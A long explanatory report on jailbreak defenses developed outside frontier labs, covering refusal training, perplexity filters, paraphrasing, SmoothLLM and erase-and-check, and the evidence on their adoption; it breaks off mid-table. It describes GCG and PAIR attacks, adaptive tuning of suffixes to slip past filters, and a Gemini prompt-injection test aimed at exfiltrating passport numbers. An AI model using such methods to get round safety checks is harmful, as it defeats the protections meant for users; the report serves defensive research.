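# Jailbreak defenses invented outside frontier labs, and whether developers adopted them

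## What a jailbreak defense does and what counts as adopting one

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Since 2023, universities, nonprofits and small companies have published many defenses against jailbreaks, many with test results in which almost no attack succeeds. Frontier developers, the companies that train and serve the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, could in principle have adopted any of these defenses. Finding out whether they did requires understanding how a model comes to refuse, where a defense can act, what the published success rates measure, and what evidence would show adoption.

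### How refusal training works, and where it gives way

A language model begins as a predictor of text. The developer trains it on an enormous corpus to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and a model fresh from this stage has little tendency to refuse anything. Refusals come from a later and much smaller round of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts x with target answers y, most of them ordinary and a few of them harmful requests with a refusal as the answer, and adjusts the model to minimize

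loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

averaged over all the pairs. Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the target answer, so every token it failed to expect adds to the loss. A refusal enters this sum just as a recipe for soup would, as one more text to imitate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a sense of the proportions: refusals making up about 5% of the data are often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers usually add a round of preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which ratings of the model's answers push it towards the kind that raters prefer.

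*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and still influential analysis, proposed two reasons why safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives. The same model has also learned to follow instructions and to continue text naturally, and an attacker can word a prompt so that refusing would conflict with both. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or format without ever having seen a refusal to one. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 that they had drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses). Both models are now old, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning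 Alignment* (2026) still uses the explanation to predict that attacks a model resists individually may succeed in combination.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located the weakness more exactly, in the first few tokens of a model's answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training, and it produced harmful output for 68.6% of them. When they forced each answer to open with a short stock apology, the rate fell to 2.1%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers. Qi and colleagues then compared safety-trained models with their untrained versions token by token and found that most of the difference was at the start of the answer. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models completed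 it more than half the time, up from almost never.

Shallow refusal comes from the training data, since people who write example answers don't normally start helping with a crime and then stop to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as a known condition of current models. However, Qi and colleagues measured it on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and outsiders cannot repeat those measurements on a closed model.

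### Three families of attack

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreaks into seven types and find that most jailbreaks published since 2023 rely on optimization, a second language model, or manipulative strategies that people designed. Jailbreaks carried out over many turns of conversation are rarer in the literature and, for most purposes, belong with human persuasion.

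The first automated attack used optimized nonsense. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader. An algorithm shortlists replacement tokens using the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would shift if a token changed. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats, to raise the probability that the answer will open with agreement. Because refusal is shallow, a model that opens with agreement generally goes on to comply. GCG needs a model's parameters, so Zou and colleagues ran it on small open-weight models, then found that the strings also worked on commercial models they could not inspect. Success rates were up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4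 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

GCG is slow. It takes roughly 256,000 queries for each harmful behavior, according to *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023). The paper's method, PAIR, replaces the optimizer with a language model. This attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model revises the prompt based on the result. The prompts are fluent English, the attacker needs only ordinary chat access, and a success often takes fewer than twenty queries. PAIR obtained harmful answers for 73% of the test behaviors from Gemini Pro and about half from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 4% from Llama-2 and 3% or less from two versions of Claude.

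People are still the best attackers. They invent a pretext or a role, or they approach the forbidden subject over many turns that each look harmless alone. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the multi-turn weakness to training data that contained few long conversations of this sort. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues held an online competition with over 500 participants. The humans succeeded in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of older attacks had failed completely.

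### The four points where a defense can act

Suppose a user asks for instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen and attaches an optimized suffix. A defense can act when the prompt reaches the developer's servers, before the target model processes it. It might score how unusual the text is and catch the gibberish suffix, or pass the text to a guard classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or harmful. It might also alter the text. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt, because optimized suffixes tend to stop working when a few characters change.

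If the prompt passes, the model processes it, and the response then depends on the model's weights, the parameters set during training. Refusal training takes effect at this point, as do defenses that train the model further on examples of attacks. In this case the suffix has worked, and the model is about to begin its answer by agreeing.

A defense can also use the model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes as it runs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple linear boundary separates harmful from harmless exchanges in the activations at certain marker tokens, and that the separation grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, could therefore flag a harmful answer while the model is still producing it. Other defenses change the activations directly.

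The last thing a defense can check is the model's answer. If the main model writes a laboratory protocol for a pathogen, a guard classifier that reads the output sees the protocol and may not see the suffix that misled the main model. An attacker can respond by asking for a disguised answer, such as one in a cipher that the large model can write but a small classifier cannot read. Wei and colleagues argued, with this sort of gap in mind, that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

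Where a defense acts also determines who can develop it. A filter on prompts or answers needs only the text, so a university can test one on a closed model through its paid interface. A defense that uses the model's weights or activations requires access to the model itself, so outside groups have to work with open-weight models, usually small ones. To adopt such a defense, a frontier developer would have to repeat the training on its own model, which Xu and colleagues count among the main obstacles to defenses based on fine-tuning.

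### What the success rates measure

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. For n attempts with responses R₁ … Rₙ,

ASR = (1/n) Σⱼ J(Rⱼ)

where J is 1 if a judge rules the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The formula is trivial and the judge is not. Early papers took a short cut: *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful whenever the output lacks all of a list of stock refusal phrases, so a rambling, useless answer could count as a success. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 88% of the time. A rule-based judge from the GCG work wrongly called 23% of the harmless responses jailbreaks, and Llama Guard, the one they finally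 chose because it rarely raised false alarms, missed 47% of the real ones. Two papers can thus report different rates for the same behavior, and a comparison between them is worth little unless the judge and the test prompts match.

A model that refused every request would have a jailbreak success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the rejection of requests that look unsafe but are benign. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B several kinds of refusal training and found that it could do well on one measure and badly on the other. With preference training, jailbreaks succeeded 3.4% of the time, but the model refused 31.6% of a set of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. With training on written-out reasoning about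 safety, it refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.6% of the time. A better result on one measure doesn't always mean a worse result on the other, since plain supervised fine-tuning did worse than preference training on both. Ordinary users would not see refusals at these rates, because most of their requests don't resemble the test prompts.

A success rate also depends on how much the attacker could see. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters, internal states and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the responses, usually without seeing the model's output probabilities. Customers of a closed model see only the responses, but security researchers conventionally assume a well-informed attacker anyway, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the tester's ignorance.

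The most important distinction is between static attacks, which the tester fixes in advance, and adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or optimizes against the particular defense. A low success rate for static attacks is weak evidence that a defense works, as research on image classifiers showed years before chatbots were jailbroken. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on the softened output probabilities of another network. This cut the success rate of an attack that altered a few pixels to cause a chosen error from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the attack had failed because it chose pixels using internal numbers that the training had made about a hundred times larger. When they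 scaled those numbers back down and made two other small changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

Other defenses have failed too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from one leading conference and broke six completely and one partially. Language-model defenses have also failed when retested, most visibly in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues tested twelve and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

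### What would show that a developer adopted a defense

When Zou and colleagues published GCG, they wrote that the best defenses for image classifiers were "almost never used in practice" because they were slow, made the classifier less accurate, and stopped only a narrow class of attacks. The evidence on whether the same has happened with language models varies widely in quality.

The strongest evidence of adoption is a developer's own statement that it runs the method in a named product. For example, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI built safe-completions into GPT-5. This training method rewards a helpful answer within safety limits instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan and colleagues work at OpenAI, so the paper documents the deployment of an in-house method. An equally clear statement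 about an outside group's method, deployed substantially as that group described it, would show direct adoption.

A developer's technical paper is somewhat weaker evidence when it describes a deployed system that takes one part from outside work but has a different overall design. This is component adoption, and identifying it requires judgment, because a resemblance may come from borrowing or from two teams having the same idea. The question comes up with Anthropic's production classifiers. A company selling a defense is weaker evidence still, because it shows that the method became a product, but the customers may be banks or retailers and may not include any frontier developer. A citation by a developer's researchers is the weakest evidence. For example, Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, cite a dozen defenses in order to break them.

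A developer may have adopted a defense without announcing it. Developers withhold much of the detail of their safeguards, with good reason, since a full description would give an adaptive attacker a place to start. Testing through the public interface will seldom settle whether a defense was adopted, because a refusal that comes from the model's weights can look the same as one that a hidden filter inserted.

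It is also hard to define who counts as outside. The natural definition covers universities, nonprofits, independent teams and small companies that do not train frontier models. NVIDIA and IBM fit it badly because both are very large, train language models and release safety tools for others to use. For this report, though, they are closer to the outside groups because they too depend on a frontier developer's engineers to put their methods into ChatGPT or Claude. If either company uses its own tool in its own product, that counts as deployment but not as adoption by a frontier developer.

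Academics with ties to the labs are a harder case. Qi's shallow-alignment paper, which proposes a defense as well as a diagnosis, has eight authors, five affiliated with Princeton and three with Google DeepMind. Researchers also move between universities and labs. Nicholas Carlini broke defensive distillation at Berkeley, co-wrote the GCG paper at Google DeepMind, and is listed under Anthropic on the 2025 retest. He presumably took what he had learned about failed defenses with him each time, and a citation search would not show that.

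## Perplexity filters and other simple input checks, 2023

Because GCG's suffixes are gibberish, a simple defense is to check whether a prompt reads like ordinary text. Two teams tested this in 2023, soon after the attack appeared. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) built a detector around a statistic called perplexity. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Neel Jain and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, tested perplexity along with two ways of rewriting the prompt. Jain's team tried plain versions of the standard kinds of defense from research on image classifiers, and did not claim to have invented anything.

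### How a perplexity filter works

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text. The training loss adds up these same negative log-probabilities. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

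Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is (80 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67. The suffix alone would have a perplexity of about 8,100. A filter that blocked everything above 1,000 would miss this attack because the ordinary text lowers the average. If the prompt had only 10 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the average would be 7 and the perplexity about 1,100, so the filter would block it.

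As one remedy, Jain and colleagues divided the prompt into windows of ten tokens, scored each window, and flagged the prompt if any score was too high. In the example, at least one window falls entirely inside the suffix and scores in the thousands, however much ordinary text surrounds the suffix.

### What the first tests found

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five small open-weight models (Vicuna, Falcon, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT), each with six or seven billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests published with GCG, so that every request without a suffix would pass. The windowed filter caught all the GCG attacks on all five models. The whole-prompt filter did the same except on ChatGLM, where it missed 1%.

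Both versions also flagged harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues judged it unacceptable for any service to drop roughly one harmless request in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead of blocking them.

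Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of every prompt with GPT-2, a small, already old model. They generated 1,407 GCG prompts against Vicuna and collected about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except some that still carried the attack's dummy starting suffix. The best single cutoff was 997.

However, some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and prompts containing code, formulas, misspellings or foreign words often scored high. A short text has few tokens to average over, so one odd token can determine the score. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, which rises to 1,045 when one letter is added.

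A GCG prompt is never that short, because the suffix adds to its length. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small decision-tree classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens. On prompts held out for testing, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks, but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. They summarized the result with a score that penalizes a missed attack more than a false alarm:

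F₂ = 5C / (5C + 4M + F)

With 355 attacks caught and 27 missed, the reported score of 94.2% allows only one or two false alarms among about 26,000 harmless test prompts.

That is far better than one in ten, but it probably overstates how well the method works. Two thirds of the harmless prompts came from a single instruction dataset, and Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that prompts from real users would have been a better test. They also ran GCG with its default settings, so the classifier learned to recognize default suffixes. An attacker who knew about the classifier could aim for suffixes with a different length or lower perplexity.

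Jain and colleagues did try an adaptive attack. They changed GCG's objective so that the optimizer minimized

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

where L_target is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing, L_ppl is low when the suffix is fluent, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.1, nearly every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With α any higher, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat, and 32% of the shorter attacks passed the windowed filter.

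GCG evidently had trouble finding strings that were both fluent and effective. Jain and colleagues found this surprising, because an optimizer attacking an image classifier can usually satisfy two such aims at once. They thought simple filters might be more useful for text than they had been for images, unless someone developed a better optimizer.

### Why fluent attacks pass

PAIR, which appeared later in 2023, produces fluent prompts from the start, so the attacker doesn't have to trade fluency against effectiveness. Human attackers have the same advantage. The 23 jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed came from a set of 79 aimed at GPT-4, and all 79 had perplexities in the range of ordinary text.

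Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference directly in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, using a perplexity filter as one of the baselines for their own defense. The table gives attack success rates first without the filter, then with it. AutoDAN-Turbo is a more recent automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
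|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 96% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-2 | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 12% | 31% → 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 0% | 32% → 32% | 60% → 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | 56% → 42% | 64% → 64% |

These were static attacks, prepared against the undefended models. The filter stopped GCG completely but, with one exception, had almost no effect on the other attacks. It did little harm to ordinary use, lowering Vicuna's accuracy on 541 harmless instructions from 38.1% to 37.7%.

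Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a request for help with a crime has low perplexity if it is written in good English. Jain and colleagues deliberately set their threshold to let such requests pass. Because the filter detects odd text rather than harmful meaning, it relies on the target model to refuse harmful requests that are worded normally, and a fluent jailbreak is a way to prevent that refusal.

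Later refinements have the same limit. *Token Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, a paper listed by Adobe Research, scores individual tokens instead of whole prompts, which should help locate a suffix but not recognize a persuasive paragraph. The filters did influence the design of attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes them as established defenses that make low perplexity "a de facto constraint" on new attacks. It also notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a cutoff of 1,000 chosen with GPT-2 would not carry over reliably to another scoring model.

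### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Jain and colleagues also tested two defenses that alter the prompt instead of blocking it. In the first, another language model paraphrases the prompt, and the target model receives only the paraphrase. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning of the request but drop a gibberish suffix, which has no meaning.

With GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% for requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing removed the attack's effect and left each model with its existing tendency to refuse. Alpaca rarely refused: it complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, and GCG still succeeded 88% of the time after paraphrasing. That small improvement came from GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request.

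Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary questions worse. Performance on AlpacaEval fell by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Some of the drop occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The experiment also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, so a user who pasted in a contract for review would have lost nearly all of it.

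An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues, who had full access to a Llama-2 paraphraser, found a prompt that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They expected such an attack to be much harder if the developer kept the paraphraser secret.

Retokenization changes how the tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens but keeps the wording the same. A tokenizer normally builds common words from smaller pieces using a fixed list of merges. Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of the merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models can usually read ordinary text in this form, probably because their training data contains many misspellings and fragments, but a GCG suffix depends on a particular sequence of tokens.

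The results were much weaker than for paraphrasing. When the tokenizer skipped 40% of merges, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not fall on Falcon. Vicuna also complied with more of the harmful requests that had no suffix, 11% instead of 6%. This increase looks like a case of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, with an unfamiliar tokenization as the unusual format. Vicuna's ordinary answers also got worse, with its win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 54% to 48%.

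### Tests on Gemini and use in toolkits

Two large companies are publicly known to have worked with these methods. Google DeepMind ran a set of experiments, and NVIDIA included an optional feature in a toolkit. Neither example shows that a frontier developer uses perplexity filtering, paraphrasing or retokenization in production, or what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the cloud platforms run in their own systems.

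Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested the perplexity filter and paraphrasing on Google's own models, citing Jain and colleagues for both. They tested them against indirect prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. In these tests, the instructions told the model to send the attacker the user's passport number.

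On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter detected 75% of the injections that ended in random-looking tokens when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless emails. It detected none of the injections from one of the attacks that wrote natural language. For Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues counted only each attack's most successful string. With the filter in place, the best random-looking string still succeeded 97.8% of the time and the best fluent one 99.8%. The Gemini 2.0 figures are more relevant because an attacker needs only one string that passes.

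Paraphrasing looked promising at first. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of two attacks to 1% or less, and reduced the rate for TAP, a fluent attack similar to PAIR, from 82.4% to 40%. It did not worsen summaries of harmless emails, though Shi and colleagues expected complicated prompts to lose detail. But on Gemini 2.0, in a task involving calendar entries, TAP succeeded 77.4% of the time against paraphrasing, and 95.2% of the time once it could adapt to the defense.

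A perplexity check may add almost no computation, because a model computes token probabilities anyway. Paraphrasing requires another model to finish before the main model can start, so the user has to wait for both. Shi and colleagues wrote that a defense that noticeably weakened Gemini was "unlikely to make it to production". For Gemini 2.5, they instead trained the model further on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. Public versions of Gemini also have guardrails outside the model. These could include a perplexity check, but nothing in the experiments suggests that they do.

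NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a library that companies can use to add safety checks to their chatbots. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, it includes two perplexity checks that users have to switch on. One looks for high perplexity at the beginning or end of a prompt, where an optimized string would normally be, with a default threshold of about 1,846. The other divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which indicate long, fluent text. This check might catch some elaborate jailbreaks written by people. However, Alon and Kamfonas found such jailbreaks in the same range of length and perplexity as ordinary prompts, so it is likely to flag some harmless long prompts too.

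NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends the checks as a fast alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe, and one that needs little compute. The scoring model is GPT-2-large, from the same family that Alon and Kamfonas used. NVIDIA also offers a trained jailbreak detector for the toolkit, *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, which it describes as ready for commercial use.

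## Randomized smoothing and certified defenses, 2023 to 2026

The perplexity and paraphrasing papers reported only how well a defense worked against the attacks they tested. Other researchers wanted a certificate, a proof that a defense holds against every attack meeting stated conditions, and they took the method from image classification. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes hundreds or thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly, so it cannot overturn a label that wins by a wide margin. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (later a co-author of the GCG paper) showed how to calculate a size below which no change can alter the winning label. According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026),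 the calculation does not carry over directly to language models, because the noise varies continuously and text consists of separate tokens, which cannot be changed by a fraction.

### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania released in October 2023, adds noise to a prompt by changing its characters at random. The defense makes N copies of the prompt, usually no more than twenty, and replaces a randomly chosen q% of the characters in each copy with random ones. One variant inserts extra characters instead, and another overwrites one continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defense cannot detect where an adversarial suffix begins or whether there is one.

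The target model then answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The defense computes

V = 1 if (1/N) Σⱼ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > 1/2, and V = 0 otherwise

where Qⱼ is an altered copy and JB is 1 for a jailbroken answer. Finally, it returns one of the answers that agree with the vote. If most copies of an attack lead to refusals, the attacker gets a refusal. A tie goes to the defender.

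Let α be the probability that the random changes break the attack in a single copy. The chance that at least half the copies break it, which Robey and colleagues call the defense success probability, is

DSP = Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10 and α = 0.7, the defense succeeds about 95% of the time. With α = 0.05, it succeeds about 0.006% of the time, far less often than a single altered copy would. Voting helps when random changes break the attack about half the time or more, and makes things worse when they rarely do.

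The guarantee therefore depends on α. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assumed that a GCG suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. Then α is simply the probability that enough of the random changes land in the suffix:

α = Σᵢ [C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] β(i), for i from k to min(M, m_S)

Here m is the length of the prompt in characters, m_S is the length of the suffix, and M is the number of characters altered. The factor β(i), which is close to 1, accounts for replacements that happen to match the original character.

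The average attack on Llama-2 had 168 characters, 96 in the suffix. If the defense makes ten copies of the prompt and alters 5% of the characters in each, or eight characters, the guaranteed chance of stopping the attack depends on k, the number of suffix characters that must change for the attack to fail. It is nearly 100% for k = 2, about 66% for k = 5 and practically zero for k = 8, because all eight changes would have to land in the suffix. Altering more characters raises these figures but also garbles more of the user's text.

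The original paper has C(M, i) where the formula above has C(m_S, i). That must be a mistake, since the probabilities of all possible numbers of hits would then add up to about 0.2% in this example instead of 100%. The mistake probably affects only the write-up, because the guarantees that Robey and colleagues plotted were high.

### Results on GCG and PAIR

SmoothLLM worked very well against static GCG attacks. GCG succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna and 51% of the time on undefended Llama-2. Both rates fell below 1% when SmoothLLM swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt. With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the rates were 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2.

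Robey was also an author of PAIR, and his dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has a chapter on each method. SmoothLLM worked less well against PAIR's fluent prompts. With ten copies and 5% of the characters altered, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. When Lin and colleagues retested SmoothLLM in May 2026 on a smaller Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 8.6% of the time and PAIR 52%.

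Robey and colleagues called adaptive attacks the gold standard for testing defenses and tried one against theirs. GCG needs gradients, which a vote over randomly altered text doesn't provide, so they attacked a substitute that altered tokens instead of characters. This kept all the copies the same length and let GCG optimize a suffix against their average. The resulting suffixes were no more effective against the real defense than ordinary GCG suffixes.

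That test is weaker than it looks because, as Athalye and colleagues had already shown for image classifiers, a lack of usable gradients can hide a weakness without removing it. When Lin and colleagues used PAIR, which needs no gradients, to revise prompts against the defended model, its success rate rose modestly, from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5.

SmoothLLM's character changes also made ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama-2's score fell from 76.7% to 62.1% when SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters swapped. When it altered 20% of the characters, models sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the phrase-matching judge counted these replies as jailbreaks.

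Robey and colleagues suggested a variant that treats a prompt as an attack only if every altered copy produces a jailbreak, and otherwise answers the original prompt. They report that it restored normal performance and kept GCG's success rate at 2% or less. As printed, however, the rule would not stop GCG, because most altered copies would lead to refusals and the defense would then return the model's jailbroken answer to the original prompt. The reported results presumably come from code that implements a different rule.

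### A later correction to the guarantee

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked whether real suffixes are k-unstable. They changed increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts aimed at seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It declined gradually, and for GCG on Llama-2 with swapped characters it followed

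ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The last term means that, on this fit, about 1.3% of attacks would survive however many characters changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the old assumption with the weaker one that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of its suffix change. This multiplies the earlier estimate of α by 1 − ε. At a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the fitted curve gives k = 6. In their example, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix, and the defense alters 24 characters per copy. This puts α at at least about 0.93, more than enough for a 95% guarantee with the ten copies they recommend.

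The new version is more realistic about GCG, but its fitted curve gives an average over hundreds of attacks, while the voting formula needs the probability that random changes will break one particular attack. An average of 5% of altered prompts still working could mean that every suffix survives one time in twenty, in which case a vote will stop nearly all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives almost every time, and an attacker who tries many suffixes will eventually find one that the vote doesn't stop. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assumed that the attacker does not adapt to the defense, and they noted that PAIR would need a higher k than GCG for the same tolerance.

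### Erase-and-check

In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed another certified defense, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It works by deleting the adversarial suffix, so it does not rely on suffixes being fragile. Since the defender doesn't know how long the suffix is, the method deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defense rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

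If an attacker adds a suffix of d tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The filter will therefore see it without the suffix. For harmful requests P and any suffix s of at most d tokens,

E[EC(P + s)] ≥ E[harmful(P)]

where EC is 1 if erase-and-check flags a prompt, harmful is 1 if the filter flags it, and E is the average over harmful requests. The defender only has to measure how often the filter catches plain harmful requests, and no suffix within the limit can push detection below that rate. Kumar and colleagues built two filters, one of them using Llama-2. Their certified accuracies were 92% and 99%, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

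This is a stronger result than SmoothLLM's because it requires no guess about how a suffix works. It covers gibberish, fluent text and suffixes that nobody has found yet. The attacker's only restriction is where the added text goes and how long it is, and loosening that restriction quickly becomes expensive:

- In suffix mode, the filter runs d + 1 times. For d = 20, that is 21 calls.
- In insertion mode, the attacker can put one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, so the defense has to try deleting every possible block. The number of calls grows roughly as the prompt length times d. A 100-token prompt with d = 20 needs 1,811.
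- In infusion mode, the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, and the defense has to try every combination of up to d deletions. The same prompt would need more than 5 × 10²⁰ calls. Even with d = 3 it would need about 167,000.

Kumar and colleagues identified running time as the main limitation. They also found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as d increased, especially with Llama-2, because the filter can wrongly flag any of the extra versions. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject about 19% of harmless prompts. The actual figure should be lower, because the shortened versions resemble one another and their errors would overlap.

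### Smoothing by rewriting

In 2024, Jiabao Ji and colleagues, including Robey, replaced SmoothLLM's random character changes with changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. Their method, semantic smoothing, rewrites each copy of the prompt with one of seven operations, such as correcting spelling, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing or paraphrasing. The model answers the rewritten copies, and the defense takes a vote. A small trained policy network can choose the operation for each prompt. Semantic smoothing has no robustness certificate.

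Lin and colleagues combined the two approaches in Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing (DR-Smoothing), published in May 2026. It first damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or words at random, then repairs it with one of the seven rewriting operations. If the model refuses most of the copies, the defense returns a refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt. In one example, the repair step turned GCG's gibberish into a coherent but pointless request to update some databases, and Vicuna refused the whole prompt.

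The table gives Lin and colleagues' results on Vicuna. The first three columns of figures show success rates for static attacks, and the fourth shows the success rate for PAIR when it could adapt to the defense. The last column shows accuracy on harmless instructions. Both rewriting methods used the trained policy.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive PAIR | Accuracy |
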